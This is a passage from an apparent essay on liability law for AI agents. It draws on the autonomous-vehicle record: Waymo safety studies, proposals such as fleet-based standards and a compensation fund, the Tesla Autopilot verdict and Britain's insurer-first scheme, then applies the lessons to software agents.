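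Polinsky and Shavell's argument does not cover harm to strangers, such as people who lose their catch when a tanker leaks oil, or neighbours hurt when a chemical plant blows up. These victims are not the company's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere, and Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger there. The hotel with false bookings is in the same position, as was Hugging Face.

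This counts against extending a common carrier's duty to software agents, because that duty would protect only people who can already take their business elsewhere.

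## Autonomous vehicles as a test of the rules

Driverless cars are AI agents that can injure strangers, and they provide the best evidence of how liability law treats AI agents. The harm is physical, so courts know how to value it, and both negligence and product liability cover it. American companies have to report crashes to the federal government. Insurers can also compare driverless cars with decades of claims against human drivers, a baseline they lack for agents that book hotels or edit code.

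### The record against human drivers

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used these reports to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities up to the end of 2024. The raw counts are not comparable, because companies had to report minor scrapes that few drivers would report, and drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

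The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data.

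The companies also write the crash accounts that researchers rely on. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model read the accounts and judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, yet the model rated 240 of them too minor to report, almost always because the written account did not mention the police. Jang also found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, this explained about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

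Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because someone outside the company files them. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, up to July 2024, with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo faced 9 property damage claims against an expected 78, and 2 injury claims against an expected 26, according to NBC Bay Area. These are reductions of 88 and 92 percent. When the comparison covered only newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, according to Waymo (2024).

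Waymo was both the subject of this study and a partner in it, so the IIHS result is better evidence that its cars are safer. The study also counted only two injury claims. If 26 is the right baseline, that count is consistent with a true reduction of about 72 to 99 percent. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the comparison covers about an eighth of the miles it had driven by then. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, said that insurers sometimes pay claims for reasons other than responsibility.

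### Judging the fleet instead of the crash

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should keep product liability but judge the safety of driving software by the record of the whole fleet. The same operating system drives every car in the fleet, so the fleet's record is evidence about the design. If tests before release showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, the manufacturer would have met its duty to program them with reasonable care. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do so by publishing the annual premium that insurers would charge for the car. Geistfeld wanted federal rules on testing and disclosure so that manufacturers would face the same duties in every state.

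Under his scheme, manufacturers would remain strictly liable for broken hardware, programming errors and, with some qualification, hacking. They would also be liable for negligence if they designed a car to favour its passengers over bystanders, a claim that pedestrians do not have under carrier law.

With a numerical target, manufacturers know what courts will expect, which reduces the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell studied. But the target does not depend on what precautions cost. In the care model, expected harm is $10 million with no precautions. If human drivers also caused $10 million of harm, testing alone would cut the developer's expected harm to $5 million and meet the target. Liability would then give the developer no reason to add live monitoring, although monitoring prevents $2.5 million of harm for $1.5 million. The published premium could provide a reason, because buyers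 would pay more for cars with monitoring if they saw that it lowered their premiums by $2.5 million.

Waymo's record would pass the test overall but fail it in San Francisco. A court would need to know which cities and crashes count, and would need figures from before release, when a company has the least experience. Rare harms are especially hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but the United States has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers could easily have covered Waymo's 50 million miles without a death.

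### Making manufacturers pay for every injury

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose replacing defect trials for highly automated cars with a federal compensation fund once those cars are common. Their summary for Bloomberg Law, *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), suggests starting when such cars make up 25 percent of registered vehicles. Manufacturers would pay into the fund, which would compensate people for any bodily injury arising from the operation of such a car, except where the owner's negligence caused it. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and in return they would lose the right to sue over one. Abraham and Rabin modeled the plan on workers' compensation.

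They expect trials over defects to become expensive and unhelpful, because experts would have to compare similar software that changes as it learns. Their scheme would give manufacturers the same incentives as general strict liability, including a reason to research accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent. A manufacturer whose cars protected passengers at the expense of pedestrians would pay for the pedestrians' injuries too.

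The details of the fund would weaken some of these incentives. At first, each manufacturer would contribute according to its market share, so a company with 20 percent of the market would save only $200,000 by preventing $1 million of injuries. Later, each manufacturer's contributions would depend on what the fund paid out for its own cars. The fund would pay unlimited medical expenses but no more than $1 million for a death, so a manufacturer might save more by preventing an injury that needs decades of care than by preventing a death. The fund would not cover property damage.

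Ellen Bublick, a law professor who reviewed the proposal for Jotwell, pointed out that weather, road design and signals from other vehicles also contribute to crashes. Someone would still have to decide which injuries the car had caused. The scheme could also make safer cars more expensive, and Abraham and Rabin suggested subsidies to offset this. They did not expect the cost to deter manufacturers much, because the profits would be large and payments to a fund are more predictable than jury verdicts.

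The 25 percent threshold is still a long way off. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless mileage was about 0.02 percent of what human drivers covered in the same places. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets, whereas Abraham and Rabin described a market in which families would own automated cars and claim through their own insurers. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the service, so an injured person has an obvious company to claim against, but still has to prove fault or a defect if Waymo contests the claim.

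### Will juries punish safer cars?

*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) warned that lawsuits could force self-driving cars off the market even if the cars made roads safer. A self-driving car can detect more than a person can, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it, even if someone else caused it. In December 2017 a motorcyclist hit a self-driving car that General Motors was testing in San Francisco. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled his lawsuit.

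Manufacturers could therefore pay more even as crashes became rarer, for example if driverless cars cut the number of crashes from 1,000 to 300 but raised the number that manufacturers pay for from 10 to 100.

A good overall safety record may not persuade a jury. General Motors argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safe overall, but a Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeal court later set the verdict aside. Marchant and Bazzi also cite experiments on "betrayal aversion", in which people react more harshly when a product sold as safe causes harm. A company that advertises its safety record may therefore increase the damages it would pay after a crash. Similar liability pressure was driving vaccines off the market before Congress intervened in 1986.

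The Waymo claims figures are somewhat reassuring, since people have not filed a flood of claims simply because the cars are unusual. But the baseline is the claims human drivers would have faced. The maker of a conventional car usually pays nothing when its owner runs a red light, whereas Waymo has no driver to share the blame. Its liability per mile may well exceed a conventional manufacturer's, as Marchant and Bazzi feared, even though it is far below a human driver's. The number of claims is also no guide to how much a jury would award after a terrible crash.

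### The Autopilot verdict

The best-known verdict involves a car that still needed a driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

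McGee settled. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Angulo won $23.1 million in compensation and Benavides' estate won $19.5 million, and the jury added punitive damages of $200 million for them to share. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

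The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake for hazards outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator. It warns that manufacturers will leave out useful technology if including some of it obliges them to include more.

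That warning is partly justified, because a car with no driver assistance would not have prompted this claim. But driver assistance also changes how people drive. IIHS notes that supervising these systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. Tesla could have built a check on drivers' attention into every car. Under the residual liability rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, Tesla would have owed nothing, because the driver was negligent.

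The punitive award changes Tesla's incentive considerably. If Tesla's 33 percent share came to $42.6 million, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Tesla would pay 33 cents per dollar of harm in compensation alone, but about $1.88 under the full verdict. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to cap the punitive award at three times Tesla's compensatory damages if it does not throw out the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that cap, Tesla would pay about $1.32 per dollar of harm.

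Damages above the full loss can make up for accidents that a company never pays for, but courts base punitive damages on how blameworthy the company was, not on that calculation. That is why Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that jurors held the driver primarily responsible. The Tesla award fits Marchant and Bazzi's prediction of large punitive damages, but the case does not test their main fear, because jurors were not judging a driverless car with a better record than human drivers.

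### Britain's insurer-first scheme

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 will let people injured by a self-driving car claim compensation without first working out whether the driver, the manufacturer or a software supplier was to blame. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim without proof of fault or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, and an insurer may refuse to pay an owner who skipped a safety-critical software update.

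Under the act, manufacturers owe the insurer only what they would have owed the victim under existing law, so they are not liable for more accidents. The act could still make them more careful, because insurers have experts, money and many similar claims to compare. In the care model, a strictly liable developer took efficient care only if at least 60 percent of victims recovered. If half of victims would sue successfully but insurers recovered their payouts in 70 percent of cases, the developer would add live monitoring. Insurers would bear the cost of accidents that nobody could explain and pass it on in premiums, so that cost would affect manufacturers only if buyers preferred cars that were cheaper to insure.

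The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system under which the government will authorise vehicles that drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, and a company will be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. In June 2025 the government said that it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and planned to bring the full act into effect in the second half of 2027. The full system is not yet running, so it is too early to know whether insurers will pursue manufacturers or charge owners more.

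### Did liability pay for the safety?

Waymo has a low crash rate and could be sued over every crash, but this does not establish that the threat of lawsuits made its cars safe. It also needs permits, has to report crashes and depends on public trust. Teoh and colleagues write that one crash each was enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, and the company settled with her family within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of damages from that of bad publicity.

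Comparing cities would not settle the question either, because Waymo develops one driving system for all its markets. The difference between its results in Phoenix and San Francisco probably has more to do with streets and traffic than with the liability law of Arizona and California. A better test would track whether companies' safety spending changed when their insurance premiums or liability rules did. The claims study doesn't include safety budgets or premiums.

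The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash, so it could affect only the design of later cars. The plaintiffs' case suggests that Tesla and its rivals will monitor drivers more closely, while the Chamber predicts that manufacturers will offer fewer safety features. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing the features of new cars before and after August 2025, allowing for any changes that regulators required. Until someone does, the verdict is evidence of what a careless design can cost a manufacturer, but it doesn't show how manufacturers respond.

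### From cars to software agents

Robotaxi companies face regulation as well as liability. California can withdraw Waymo's permit to carry paying passengers, and *Regulating Robotaxis* reports that states also require automated driving companies to carry more insurance than ordinary motorists. Shopping and coding agents need no such permit, so the safety record of robotaxis is a poor guide to how safe those agents would be if they faced only the same liability.

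Software agents also have no crash reports, no measure like mileage and no human baseline. A developer may know how many tasks its agents complete, but nobody publishes how often human clerks delete live records by mistake. Geistfeld's test could still work for routine tasks that people perform in large numbers and whose errors come to light. If bookkeepers sent one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account and an agent sent one in 30,000, the agent would pass. There is no obvious human baseline for hundreds of agents probing other companies' systems at once. Jang's findings suggest that any reporting rule should require the agent's logs as well as the developer's account of what happened.

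Waymo has far more control over its cars than most developers have over their agents, because deployers and users choose an agent's permissions and instructions. An agent that asks a busy employee to approve its actions is more like Tesla's Autopilot, and its developer could face the argument made against Tesla, that the company should have checked whether anyone was paying attention. Abraham and Rabin expected carmakers to use contracts to pass incentives on to their suppliers. AI developers are often suppliers, but their standard terms pass losses on to customers. A scheme that made developers pay for every injury would need to override those terms.

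The harm a car can do is limited by its size, speed and location. A faulty update could cause crashes in several cities, but each crash would injure only people nearby, and the operator could take the fleet off the road. This makes the losses easier to insure. A software agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of customers before anyone notices, and an attack on critical infrastructure could cost more than the agent's developer is worth. Waymo's claims record does not help an insurer price such risks.

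Marchant and Bazzi point out that a driverless car company can learn from a single accident and update its whole fleet, whereas a human driver's mistake teaches other drivers very little. A developer of AI agents can also correct a mistake for every customer at once, so each dollar it spends on a fix can prevent many accidents. But it has to learn of the mistake first, which can be harder than learning of a car crash. A hotel with false bookings, for example, may never find out which developer's agent made them.
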